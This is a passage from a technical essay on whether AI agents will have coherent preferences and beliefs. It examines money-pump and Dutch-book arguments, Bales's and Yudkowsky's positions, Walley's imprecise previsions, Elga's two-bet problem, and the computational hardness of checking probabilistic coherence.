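Yudkowsky concedes that the argument could fail in several ways. One is that some violations may do no damage, so removing them isn't worth even a tiny amount of computing power. Humans could predict such violations, but nobody could use them to make the agent waste anything or end up with something it likes less. This is a bigger loophole than the Arbital article suggests. An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps just by remembering what it has refused, and Thornley proposes giving AI systems incomplete preferences on purpose. If developers did that, humans could confidently predict a violation of completeness, and neither the AI nor its developers would have a financial reason to remove it.

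Another possibility is a kind of optimisation that is strong enough to produce an advanced AI but is sure to overlook a particular flaw. For example, a company that tested its AI only on single purchases would never see a loss that appears only after three purchases. Yudkowsky adds that the flaw would last only if the AI also left it in place when improving itself.

There may also be something better than probability theory and expected utility that humans haven't discovered, and an AI that used it might be incoherent by current standards. Yudkowsky replies that this wouldn't let anybody predict a specific violation unless they knew the alternative and it led to the equivalent of taking taxis in circles. This seems right, but it defends only the claim about prediction, since the AI would still be incoherent by current standards.

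The last loophole is in how people use the conclusion. Yudkowsky moves from "we can't predict any specific violation" to "we should reason about the AI as if it were coherent", and doesn't yet see a relevant case where this step would fail. Security seems to be such a case, because a company that reasoned this way about its AI would see no need to limit repeated trades with the same customer. If the AI had an exploitable flaw that nobody had predicted, the company would discover it by losing money. Yudkowsky does advise developers not to let an AI's safety depend on its becoming coherent, at least without further safeguards.

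### Foresight, profit and repair

Discussions of this argument tend to run together three standards that an AI might meet:

- Foresight: it has no violation that humans can foresee.
- Profit: it has no violation that an available adversary can profit from. This is relative coherence.
- Repair: it has no violation that is worth the cost of repairing.

Yudkowsky's preferred version combines foresight and repair, because it assumes that any flaw big enough for humans to notice is worth fixing. The fallback position in Bales is about profit, because it concerns exploits that humans can carry out, but Bales cites Yudkowsky's article for it, and that article is about foresight. The distinction matters because an AI can meet any one of these three standards while failing the other two.

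Suppose an AI buys and sells trading cards for an online shop. Somebody writes a program that tries thousands of random sequences of small trades with the AI and records which ones make money. One sequence of seven trades makes $2 every time. Nobody, not even the program's author, could have predicted this, and nobody can explain it. So the AI met the foresight standard before the search. But an available adversary could profit from the flaw, and the shop could have found and fixed it for a few dollars by running the same search.

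This kind of case is a problem for any attempt to infer safety from what humans can foresee. Flaws that humans can predict take little effort to find, but so do many that humans can't predict, because trial and error doesn't require understanding. Something similar happened to superhuman Go programs.

Suppose a warehouse robot prefers bay 2 to bay 1, bay 3 to bay 2, and bay 1 to bay 3. It spends every night moving the same pallet around the three bays, and the staff know it will do this again tomorrow. No outsider can make money from it, so the robot meets the profit standard, but it wastes electricity and a programmer could fix it in an hour.

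There are larger cases of foreseeable mistakes that outsiders can't profit from. As Arbital notes, a company's share price often rises as soon as it fires its chief executive or abandons some other mistake that many traders had recognised for years. The traders couldn't make a profit by correcting the mistake, so it continued. (These may be ordinary bad decisions instead of inconsistencies, but they persist for the same reason.)

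Finally, suppose an AI at a currency kiosk rounds every conversion in the customer's favour, so that anybody who changes dollars into euros and back gains a cent. Everybody knows about this, but the kiosk serves each customer only once a day and changing the rounding would cost several thousand dollars, so the owner leaves it alone.

| Example | Can humans foresee the flaw? | Can an available adversary profit? | Is it worth repairing? |
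| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card trader | No | Yes | Yes |
| Warehouse robot | Yes | No | Yes |
| Currency kiosk | Yes | Yes | No |

### Bales's case against the premise that AI will avoid exploitation

Bales accepts that optimisation will probably make AI less exploitable, but doubts that it will make AI immune to exploitation. Some of the evidence comes from institutions. Company boards keep deciding by majority vote even though this can produce circular preferences, and democracies have a similar problem. States compete hard for wealth and military power, yet their preferences can become circular as one government replaces another. Omohundro had also noticed that conflict between rational parts often makes the whole irrational.

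Institutions are fairly weak evidence about AI, though. To money-pump a company board, somebody would have to get a series of proposals onto its agenda, and the directors would probably notice that they were voting on the same thing repeatedly. An AI that trades with the public may get thousands of offers a day from strangers and may not remember any of them.

Bales also considers whether intelligence could make agents more exploitable. Humans violate the axioms in various ways, while many other animals come close to satisfying them. This may be because intelligent agents make finer distinctions, so their preferences can violate the axioms in more ways. An agent that distinguishes 100 options has 161,700 sets of three that could form a cycle, compared with one set for an agent that distinguishes three. Bales calls these initial arguments "handwavey". The animal comparison also doesn't establish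 that the extra violations harm humans much.

The more detailed case is about the benefits and drawbacks of immunity to money pumps. Immunity has no benefit against purely hypothetical exploiters, and real ones can still get the AI's money by lying or by knowing more than it does. Bales doesn't conclude that the benefit is zero, since some exploiters might not use those other methods. The benefit therefore depends on how easy the other methods are. If an AI is hard to deceive but easy to trade with, money pumps may be an adversary's best option.

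One drawback of working on consistency is that it takes effort away from other improvements. With enough optimisation, developers could do both, but Bales notes that we may never reach that point. Satisfying the axioms also takes computation, which an agent can reduce only by describing the world more coarsely or by accepting an approximation.

A less obvious problem arises if an AI trains its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To give the successor transitive preferences, it has to change one of these, so suppose the successor prefers A to C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A. But the original AI prefers C to A, so from its point of view the successor is paying to make things worse. Reversing a different preference would cause the same problem with a different pair. Bales notes that the argument assumes the AI cares about these outcomes regardless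 of which system gets them.

This is a problem for Omohundro's prediction that a self-improving AI would remove all its irrationalities if it had the resources, because the AI may object to the result as well as to the resources required. Human developers aren't attached to the AI's circular preferences, so this objection gives them no reason to leave those preferences in place.

Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. Bales gives no numbers to support this judgement, and the balance probably varies from flaw to flaw.

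### A repair test

A developer who knows about a flaw can estimate whether it is worth fixing. If *N* is the number of dealings the AI will have, *q* is the chance that the other side uses the flaw in any one of them, *L* is the loss each time and *R* is the cost of the repair, then the repair pays for itself when

$$N \times q \times L > R$$

As an illustration, suppose an AI will have 10,000 dealings, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance that the customer discovers a trick worth 3 cents. The expected loss is 10,000 × 0.001 × $0.03, or 30 cents. If the repair costs $1, the developer should leave the flaw alone. If somebody then posts the trick online and customers use it in half of all dealings, the expected loss over another 10,000 dealings is 10,000 × 0.5 × $0.03, or $150. The repair is now worth making, even though the AI's preferences haven't changed. The break-even point is a 1-in-300 chance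 per dealing.

A developer who looks ahead might not want to wait. If 1 in 1,000 customers discovers the trick, about ten will do so during the first 10,000 dealings. If each of the ten has a 10% chance of posting it, the chance that at least one does is about 65%, and 65% of $150 is about $98. But the developer can still repair the flaw after the trick becomes public, and until then it loses only $1.50 per hundred dealings. Waiting therefore costs a developer who checks the accounts once a year much more than one who notices quickly.

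All this assumes the developer knows about the flaw. If finding it in advance would cost $500 in testing, even the public loss of $150 wouldn't justify the search, and the sensible policy is to let customers find it. The AI then becomes relatively coherent only after somebody has exploited it, and only with respect to the tricks they used.

If many companies use the same model, their copies share its flaws. If 1,000 shops each have 10,000 dealings, their total expected loss before the trick becomes public is $300, compared with 30 cents for one shop, and a single $1 repair might protect all of them. This makes early repair more attractive. But sharing a model also helps adversaries, who can practise on one copy and use what they learn on the others. If the trick becomes public, the total loss across the shops is $150,000.

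Some evidence suggests that AI systems make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with showing that when several institutions use the same model, its errors become perfectly correlated across them. Using different models may reduce this correlation less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may therefore overstate how diverse a group of models is. This evidence is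 mostly about wrong answers to questions, and it is a further guess that models also share exploitable preferences.

### A weaker premise

It isn't clear that training supplies the pressure the argument needs. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doubts that optimisation will penalise sure losses and so eliminate them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that the longer models reasoned, the more their errors varied from one attempt to the next. In one family of models, larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions but not on the hardest. The study measured how much errors vary, not whether preferences violate the axioms, but its results give little reason to assume that scale alone removes inconsistency.

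Bales therefore falls back on the claim that optimisation will push AI towards immunity from exploitation, especially in situations it is likely to encounter and against exploits humans can carry out.

The limit to likely situations fits the repair test, because a flaw does more harm when it comes up more often. It also fits current training methods. Bales notes that developers optimise AI in a training environment, so the results should hold best in similar environments.

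The limit to what humans can manage is harder to define. The person with the card-trading program couldn't have found the seven trades by thinking, but could find them by running a search overnight. If the premise covers only what people can work out unaided, an AI could satisfy it and still lose money to ordinary customers with ordinary software. The premise should cover whatever the AI's actual adversaries can do with the tools they have, including other AI systems. Developers would have to keep checking it as those tools improve.

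## Theorems on imprecise probability: avoiding sure loss without full coherence

Better tools help an adversary only if a Dutch book exists. The Dutch Book theorem guarantees that one exists against any agent whose prices violate the probability axioms, but it assumes that the agent has one price for each bet and will buy or sell at that price. An agent that quotes separate buying and selling prices, as real market makers do, can avoid a sure loss on every possible set of bets without having single-number probabilities.

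### Buying prices and selling prices

Suppose a dealer will pay up to 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, will sell one for 55 cents or more, and won't trade at prices in between. The highest buying price is the dealer's lower prevision for the ticket, and the lowest selling price is the upper prevision. An agent has imprecise probabilities when there is a gap between the two. This dealer's belief about rain is a range from 0.40 to 0.55.

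De Finetti's theory has no such gap because it assumes that anyone who won't buy a bet at a given price must be willing to sell it at that price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* on imprecise probability credits C.A.B. Smith with questioning this assumption in 1961. P.M. Williams worked on weakening it in 1975, and Peter Walley built a full theory of statistical inference on separate buying and selling prices in 1991.

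Buying prices describe the dealer completely. Selling a rain ticket for 55 cents has the same result as buying a no-rain ticket for 45 cents. In both trades, the dealer gains 55 cents if it stays dry and loses 45 cents if it rains.

Miranda, in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, gives the two main conditions in Walley's theory. Let *f* be a gamble that pays *f(ω)* in outcome *ω*, and let an underlined *P(f)* be the most the agent will pay for it. (Strictly, the agent will pay any amount below this figure, and may or may not pay the figure itself.) The agent avoids sure loss if, for every finite list of gambles it has priced, with repeats allowed,

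$$\sup_{\omega}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f_i(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_i)\right]\;\ge\;0$$

The part after the sum sign is the agent's profit on one gamble, and "sup" refers to the best outcome. The condition therefore forbids only Dutch books, since it requires that the agent at least break even in the best case, whatever it buys.

Walley's second condition, which he called coherence, subtracts some number *m* of purchases of one further gamble:

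$$\sup_{\omega}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f_i(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_i)\right]-m\left[f_0(\omega)-\underline{P}(f_0)\right]\right)\;\ge\;0$$

If this condition fails, the agent accepts some set of purchases that turns out worse, in every outcome, than buying *m* copies of the further gamble at the stated price. The agent should therefore be willing to pay more for that gamble. The condition forbids any buying price lower than the agent's other prices imply. Setting *m* to zero gives the first condition, so an agent that meets the second also avoids sure loss.

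Walley calls his condition "coherence", but it is much weaker than full coherence. An agent can be Walley-coherent without having a single probability for rain. To get ordinary probabilities, the inequality has to hold for any number of purchases combined with any number of sales, all at the same prices.

### Three agents

The first agent makes the same mistake as the agent in the earlier two-ticket example. It will pay 60 cents for a $1 ticket on an event A and 50 cents for a $1 ticket on not-A, so it is certain to lose 10 cents if it buys both.

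The second agent will pay 20 cents for a ticket on *a*, 30 cents for a ticket on *b*, and 40 cents for a ticket on "*a* or *b*", where *a* and *b* can't both happen. Nobody can make it lose for certain by selling it these tickets, so it avoids sure loss. But it isn't Walley-coherent, because it will spend 50 cents on separate tickets for *a* and *b* and only 40 cents on the "*a* or *b*" ticket, which pays exactly what the pair pays.

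A seller can take some advantage of this by splitting an "*a* or *b*" ticket into its two parts, which the agent will buy for 50 cents instead of 40. This still isn't a sure loss, since the agent makes 50 cents if either event happens. It would become a sure loss if the agent also offered to sell tickets on "*a* or *b*" for 45 cents, because the seller could then sell the agent the two parts and buy back the whole.

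The third agent faces an urn described by Bradley (2012), in *Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities*. It contains 100 marbles. Thirty are red and the rest are yellow or blue, in unknown proportion. A very cautious agent might quote these prices for $1 tickets on the next marble drawn:

| Ticket | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Yellow | $0 | $0.70 |
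| Blue | $0 | $0.70 |
| Yellow or blue | $0.70 | $0.70 |

These prices are Walley-coherent. The agent will pay 70 cents for a bet on "yellow or blue" but nothing for a bet on either color alone, because there may be no yellow marbles, or no blue ones. The agent isn't fully coherent, since it has no single probability for yellow.

Bradley shows that this agent would be sure to lose money if somebody could force it to take one side of every bet. It won't pay 10 cents for a ticket on yellow, so it would have to pay 90 cents for a ticket on not-yellow, and for the same reason 90 cents for one on not-blue. It is willing to pay 60 cents for one on not-red. The three tickets cost $2.40, and exactly two of them will pay $1 each, because the marble has only one colour, so the agent loses 40 cents.

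Bradley objects that refusing to bet on yellow can mean two things. The agent may have evidence against yellow, in which case it should be glad to bet on not-yellow, or it may have very little evidence, in which case it has reason to refuse both bets. The Dutch book works only on an agent that isn't allowed to refuse, and most adversaries can only offer bets.

### A probability that fits

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), which applies betting arguments to language models, restates the central theorem, which comes from Walley. An agent avoids sure loss exactly when some ordinary probability function gives each event a probability no lower than the agent's buying price and no higher than its selling price.

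One direction is easy to prove. If a function fits, then by the expected values it gives, everything the agent buys costs no more than its expected payoff, and everything it sells brings in at least its expected payoff. Any combination of these trades therefore has an expected gain of zero or more, so it cannot lose money in every outcome. Conversely, if no function fits, a standard result about convex sets shows that some combination of trades loses money in every outcome.

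For the first agent, no probability function fits, because A would need a probability of at least 0.6 and not-A at least 0.5, which sum to more than 1. For the second, a function that assigns 0.2 to *a* and 0.3 to *b* fits, because it assigns 0.5 to "*a* or *b*", which is above the quoted 0.4. For the third, each possible number of yellow marbles from 0 to 70 gives a function that fits.

The theorem also gives a simple way to describe Walley-coherence. An agent is Walley-coherent if its buying price for each event equals the event's lowest probability among all the functions that fit. The second agent is not Walley-coherent because every function that fits gives "*a* or *b*" at least 0.5. A fully coherent agent that prices everything has exactly one function that fits.

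None of this depends on how clever the adversary is. If a function fits, there is no Dutch book, and an adversary with unlimited computing power will search for one in vain. The agent doesn't need to know which function fits, or even that one does. (Finding out is harder. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) is about how to do it, and the cost can grow quickly with the number of events.)

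There is also an easy way to construct prices that are certain to pass. The agent starts with an ordinary probability function *P₀* and moves each buying price part of the way towards the worst payoff:

$$\underline{P}(f)=(1-\delta)\,P_0(f)+\delta\,\inf f$$

Here "inf *f*" is the worst payoff and *δ* is a number between 0 and 1. With *δ* = 0.1, an agent that thinks a coin is fair will buy a ticket that pays $1 on heads for 45 cents and sell one for 55 cents. These prices are Walley-coherent for any *δ*.

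### Natural extension

The second agent's problem has a mechanical solution, which Walley called natural extension. It replaces each buying price with the highest price that the agent's existing commitments already imply:

$$\underline{E}(f)=\min\{P(f) : P \text{ fits the agent's prices}\}$$

This raises the price of "*a* or *b*" from 40 cents to 50 and leaves the other two prices unchanged. It is the most cautious repair in the sense that any other Walley-coherent prices at least as high as the old ones would commit the agent to paying as much or more.

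Natural extension also sets prices for gambles that the agent has never considered. In an example from Miranda, a game-show contestant draws a ball from an urn and doesn't know the mixture of colours. The contestant will pay up to €4,000 for a prize worth nothing if the ball is green, €5,000 if it is red and €9,000 if it is black. The host then offers a new prize worth €2,000, €3,000 or €4,000. The worst case alone would justify paying €2,000. But the earlier price justifies more:

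| Purchase | Green | Red | Black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fifth of the old prize, for €800 | −€800 | +€200 | +€1,000 |
| The new prize, for €2,800 | −€800 | +€200 | +€1,200 |

The second purchase is at least as good as the first whatever the colour, so anyone who accepts the first should accept the second. The highest price this reasoning can justify is €2,800.

The method can't help the first agent, which pays $1.10 for $1. An agent that accepts one sure loss implicitly accepts a million times that loss. Almost any other purchase would be better than that, so by the same reasoning the agent should pay any price for anything, and the formula gives infinity. The agent has to lower one of its original prices first, and the mathematics doesn't determine which.

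### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument against imprecise probabilities concerns a gain. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, offers an agent two bets on some claim H, one immediately after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

An agent who accepts both bets wins $5 whatever happens. The agent knows in advance that both will be offered, cares only about money, and learns nothing about H between them. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent will accept at least one of the bets.

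An agent with a single probability *x* for H always accepts at least one of the two bets. Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25*x* dollars, which is positive if *x* is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25*x* − 10 dollars, which is positive if *x* is above 0.4. Since every *x* is below 0.6 or above 0.4, at least one bet has a positive expected value.

Now suppose the agent's probability for H is the range from 0.1 to 0.8. Bet A then has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and Bet B between −$7.50 and $10. Refusing either bet seems reasonable, but an agent that refuses both has turned down $5.

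Elga considers several rules that would prevent this. The agent could bet as if its probability were the midpoint of its range, 45%, but then it would value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45, and there would be little point in having a range. It could narrow its range after refusing Bet A, but refusing a bet isn't evidence about H. Or it could plan to accept Bet B if it refuses Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B has the same consequences whether or not anybody offered Bet A earlier, so an agent that cares only about money has no reason to treat the two situations differently.

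This last argument closely resembles Gustafsson's case against resolute choice and can be answered in the same way, with Thornley's rule that an agent with incomplete preferences never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has refused Bet A has turned down a guaranteed $5. Ending up with nothing would be worse, so it takes Bet B.

Another reply is that Elga overlooked a rule. Suppose the agent judges each option by its lowest expected value across the range, picks the option for which this is highest, and looks ahead. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, works through the numbers:

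| First decision | Lowest expected value of then accepting Bet B | Lowest expected value of then refusing Bet B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accept Bet A | $5 | −$5 |
| Refuse Bet A | −$7.50 | $0 |

The agent will make the same choice on Bet B as on Bet A, so its first decision is effectively between $5 and nothing, and it takes the $5. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves that an agent using this rule never refuses both bets, provided it knows its own beliefs, remembers its choices and expects to stay rational. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the rule escapes the original argument, but adds that it sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information.

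More permissive rules can also let an agent refuse both bets. Chandler shows this for the rule that an option is acceptable if it is best according to at least one probability function in the agent's set. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think Elga's assumptions about sequences of choices are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), they regard rules that merely permit refusing both bets as legitimate, and they point out that Elga's argument would also rule out goods that can't be compared.

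Mahtani agrees with Elga that refusing both bets is irrational and doesn't think the look-ahead reply works, because people with imprecise probabilities waver. Someone asked to spend 45 cents on a ticket that pays $1 if it rains in London on some distant date might say yes at ten o'clock and no at five past. An agent like this can't predict its response to Bet B, so it can't reason backwards from it. This is a fair description of people, but it is less clear that it applies to a machine programmed to follow the rule, whose decisions may be entirely predictable.

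### Missed gains and certain losses

Elga compares the guaranteed $5 to a Dutch book. The comparison is reasonable as a point about rationality, but the two are very different for an adversary. Whoever offers Bets A and B loses $5 if the agent accepts both and gains nothing if the agent refuses both, so an adversary has no reason to offer them.

An adversary also cannot easily take the $5 from an agent that already has it. An agent that held both bets and sold only at its upper prices would ask $12.50 for Bet A and $10 for Bet B.

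A missed gain can still hurt the agent, because a rival might take it. This matters most for agents with very wide ranges. An agent that won't pay anything for any ticket, and won't sell one for less than $1, cannot lose money but will never do any business. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* notes that avoiding sure loss allows a buying price below the worst possible payoff, so an agent could refuse to pay $6 for something certain to pay at least $10. Walley-coherence forbids that, but it still allows the agent to refuse Elga's bets when they come one at a time. Losing business to rivals may therefore push agents towards narrower ranges, until narrowing them further would cost more than it earns.

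An imprecise agent risks a sure loss when it trades inside its range. Suppose the agent with the range from 0.1 to 0.8 sometimes accepts a bet because one of the probabilities in the range favours it. It might pay 70 cents for a ticket on H, then 70 cents for a ticket on not-H, spending $1.40 on tickets that together return $1. Mahtani's wavering bettors are open to this, and an adversary doesn't need to predict them, since it can keep making offers until they have accepted both bets. *How to be imprecise and yet immune to sure loss* (2021) finds that agents that adopt a precise probability whenever they have to decide, and drop it afterwards, aren't necessarily immune to sure loss either. Choosing the temporary probability by a kind of geometric averaging fixes this.

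The look-ahead rule that handles Elga's bets also has a weakness, related to the one Elga mentions. Suppose an agent has no idea how likely H is, so its probabilities for H range from 0 to 1. Somebody has tossed a fair coin and covered it. The agent holds a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is heads and H is true, or if the coin is tails and H is false. The ticket is worth 50 cents whatever the probability of H. But once the agent sees the coin, the ticket becomes a bet on H or against it, and its lowest expected value is zero. An adversary could then buy it for 10 cents. An agent that foresees this will pay 20 cents to keep the coin covered, although it could have looked, refused to sell and kept the ticket for free. This is an upfront money pump like Gustafsson's.

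An agent can avoid both problems by trading only when every probability function in its set gives the trade an expected gain of zero or more. In the coin example, it would look at the coin and then refuse the 10 cents, because for all it knows the ticket is worth a dollar. When it learns something, it updates every function in the set in the usual way.

This agent is immune to sure loss over any series of trades, even though it has no single probability function and may well refuse both of Elga's bets. Under any function in its set, each trade had an expected gain of zero or more when the agent accepted it. The whole series therefore does too, so it can't lose money in every outcome. This holds even if the adversary plans the whole series in advance with unlimited computing power, as long as it can't compel the agent to trade and knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't.

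## Theorems on computation: the cost of full coherence

The cautious agent just described has to check each trade against every probability function in its set. It can do this by hand with three tickets, but with many logically linked claims the check can take longer than any computer could run. Even the simpler task of checking whether a list of single-number probabilities is coherent can take that long.

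Suppose an agent assigns probabilities to 30 yes-or-no propositions and to combinations of them, such as "the first or the seventh". Each way of making the 30 propositions true or false is a possible world, so there are 2³⁰ worlds, about a billion. With 60 propositions, there would be about a billion billion. The agent's probabilities are coherent if one can divide a total probability of 1 among the worlds so that each claim's probability, summed over the worlds where it is true, equals the one the agent assigned.

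### Colouring a map

Coherence is sometimes easy to check. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability*, repeat an example from the AI researcher Nils Nilsson in which A has probability 0.8 and B has probability 0.3. "A or B" can't then have probability 0.6, because it is true whenever A is, so its probability must be at least 0.8.

But they proved that the general problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, even if it is hard to find. For example, checking a completed sudoku takes much less work than completing one. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. *Betting Boolean-Style* (Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues, 2003) explains that most computer scientists believe no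 such method exists and that the worst cases take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

The proof turns a colouring puzzle into a list of probabilities. Suppose an artist will colour a map in red, green and blue. An agent gives every country a one-in-three chance of each colour. The agent is also certain that no country will get two colours and that no two neighbours will share a colour.

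If the map can be coloured that way, the agent's probabilities are coherent. Rotating the colours of one valid colouring gives two more, and giving each of the three a probability of one third produces the agent's probabilities. If the map can't be coloured that way, the probabilities are incoherent, because they imply that the artist is certain to produce a valid colouring. So a fast test for coherence would also be a fast test for whether three colours are enough, a problem already known to be NP-complete.

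Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg all border each other, so three colours aren't enough to keep neighbours from matching. For each country, a bookie can sell the agent a ticket that pays $1 if that country is red, at a total price of $1.33 for the four. The agent is certain that neighbours won't match, so for each of the six pairs it will also give the bookie a ticket that pays $1 if both countries are red.

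| Countries coloured red | Agent receives | Agent pays out on pairs | Agent's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | $0 | $0 | −$1.33 |
| 1 | $1 | $0 | −$0.33 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | −$0.33 |
| 3 | $3 | $3 | −$1.33 |
| 4 | $4 | $6 | −$3.33 |

The agent's probabilities for any three of these countries are coherent, since each of the three can have its own colour. The inconsistency appears only when somebody considers all four together. It is harder to find on other maps. Nevada and the five states around it also need four colours, although no four of them all border each other. On a map with hundreds of countries, the inconsistency might appear only when somebody considers most of them together.

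Dragonevskiy points out that a computer can check all groups of claims of any fixed size in a reasonable time, while checking full coherence is NP-complete. With 30 claims, for example, there are only 4,060 groups of three. Dragonevskiy concludes that any agent with limited computing power, human or machine, can be coherent only up to some level. This seems right about what can be guaranteed, but NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular agents may have beliefs that are easy to check. For example, Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a fast way to check claims that link propositions in pairs, as long as the links never form a loop.

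### Coherent beliefs, incoherent prices

Building coherent beliefs is easier than checking whether an existing list of probabilities is coherent. The usual tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram that records which propositions depend directly on which others, with a small table of probabilities for each. If each of 30 propositions depends directly on at most three others, the network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers. Any choice of numbers between 0 and 1 gives a coherent set of probabilities over all billion worlds.

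Getting answers out of the network is difficult because the agent may have to add up the probabilities of a huge number of worlds to find the probability of one proposition given some evidence. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* notes that some kinds of network are easier. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the answers is also NP-hard. CNRS's *Computational complexity of Bayesian inference* concludes that the only solution is to simplify. So an agent could have a perfectly coherent network and still quote incoherent prices, because it estimates each answer separately and the errors don't match.

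An agent can avoid this problem by quoting separate buying and selling prices. If it gives A probability 0.6 and B probability 0.5, then "A and B" must have a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. The agent can buy at 10 cents and sell at 50 cents without working out how A and B are related. If it prices all its compound claims using simple bounds like these, any probability function that matches its probabilities for the basic propositions also fits all its other prices, so there is no Dutch book against it.

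An agent using this method loses business because its buying and selling prices can be far apart. For ten propositions with probability 0.9 each, its buying price for a ticket on all ten is zero and its selling price is 90 cents. The hardness results therefore show that avoiding sure loss takes a lot of computation for an agent that also wants to quote precise prices on complicated claims, not that it does so in general.

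### Acting as if maximising expected utility

The prediction about AI is only that a system will act as if it calculated expected utilities, whether or not it does. Bales discusses an objection to this weaker claim, from work by van Rooij and colleagues and by Bossaerts and colleagues, both in 2018. If an agent would always choose what the calculation recommends, then its dispositions are a full set of correct answers to an intractable problem. Whatever produced those answers, whether training, evolution or design, would also have needed to solve the problem. So we shouldn't expect any real agent to behave this way.

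Bales replies that an agent can make the calculation manageable by using a coarser model of the world. Bales adds that even if exact maximisation is infeasible, some tractable process may approximate it, in which case expected utility theory would still be a good but imperfect model of the agent.

The first reply works, but it has a drawback, which Bales acknowledges. An agent that tracks 10 of the 30 propositions has only 1,024 worlds to consider and can be exactly coherent about them, but it will treat situations that differ only in the other 20 as the same. The second reply is fine for predicting roughly what an AI will do, but weaker as a defence against exploitation. An agent whose prices are all within a cent of coherent ones is close to an expected utility maximiser by most standards, but it can still lose a lot of money if a bookie can repeat the trade often enough.

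The objection therefore seems to succeed against full coherence in a complicated world. It is much weaker against relative coherence, because the bookie has limited computing power too.

### The adversary's search problem

Georgakopoulos and colleagues show that if 100 stated probabilities are coherent, then some list of at most 101 worlds, with a probability for each, reproduces all of them. In the map example, three worlds are enough. The list may be hard to find, but anyone who has it can quickly check that the stated probabilities are coherent.

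Incoherence probably has no short proof in general. A Dutch book is short, since it needs only one stake per claim, but the bookie also has to prove that it wins in every possible world, and there may be a billion worlds to check.

A sure profit can be hard to identify even when only one ticket is involved. In an example from Fortnow and colleagues, somebody offers 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a long logical formula is true. The seller is certain to make 50 cents if no combination of facts could make the formula true, but otherwise might lose 50 cents. To be sure of the profit, the seller has to know that the formula can never be true, and no quick general method for establishing this is known.

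A reasonable buyer might not pay 50 cents for a ticket that could be impossible to win, so Fortnow and colleagues also give a version with two tickets. In a simplified form, one ticket pays $1 if the formula is true or a coin lands heads, and the other pays $1 if the formula is true or the coin lands tails. Paying 60 cents for either looks reasonable. But if the formula can't be true, exactly one ticket pays, and someone who bought both at that price is certain to lose 20 cents.

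An adversary may therefore have a winning book without being able to prove that it wins. The proof matters less if the adversary is willing to take a risk. A bookie who tests a book against a million randomly chosen worlds and never loses may decide to offer it, although the few worlds in which it loses could be the likely ones. The bookie's expected profit isn't guaranteed, but the agent may still lose money.

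Finding a riskless combination of bets is as hard as the problems just described if the adversary can accept any fraction of each bet. If it must take each bet whole or not at all, the problem is in a class that most computer scientists think is harder still. Fortnow and colleagues say of problems in this class that "you can't even tell if you've been lucky." But when bets can be divided and there are few enough propositions to list all the worlds, a standard method called linear programming finds any Dutch book quickly. The difficulty of the search gives an inconsistent agent some protection only if it bets on many linked claims, and even then its inconsistencies may be easy to find.

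### Planted flaws

So far the adversary has searched for an existing inconsistency. An adversary who designs the bets can do better, because creating a hard problem is often much easier than solving it.

*Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012; first presented in 2010) illustrates this with multiplication. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors from the product takes more work. According to the paper, no computer could factor a thousand-digit number in any plausible amount of time.

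This is enough to construct a sure loss. Suppose a seller who did the multiplication offers an agent tickets on the last digit of the smaller factor. The digit has to be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the agent prices each ticket at 25 cents. The agent buys the ticket on 7 from the seller. The smaller factor is 5,683, so this ticket doesn't pay in any possible world. Unlike the bookie with the long formula, the seller can prove this by revealing the factors.

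The example is hard to classify as narrow or broad exploitation. The seller knew something relevant that the agent didn't, which suggests broad exploitation. But the agent had all the information it needed to work out the answer and lacked only time. An agent can protect itself by being wary of bets on puzzles that the other side has chosen, just as a market maker is wary of a customer who is keen to buy.

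The main result in the paper is about a more realistic product. A bank pools many loans and sells securities that pay a fixed sum unless too many loans in the pool default. The bank knows which classes of loan are bad, and the buyers don't. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose each pool has 100 loans, good loans default half the time, bad loans always default, and the security pays nothing if more than 65 loans default:

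| Bad loans in the pool | Chance that the security pays nothing |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.4% |
| 30 | 45% |

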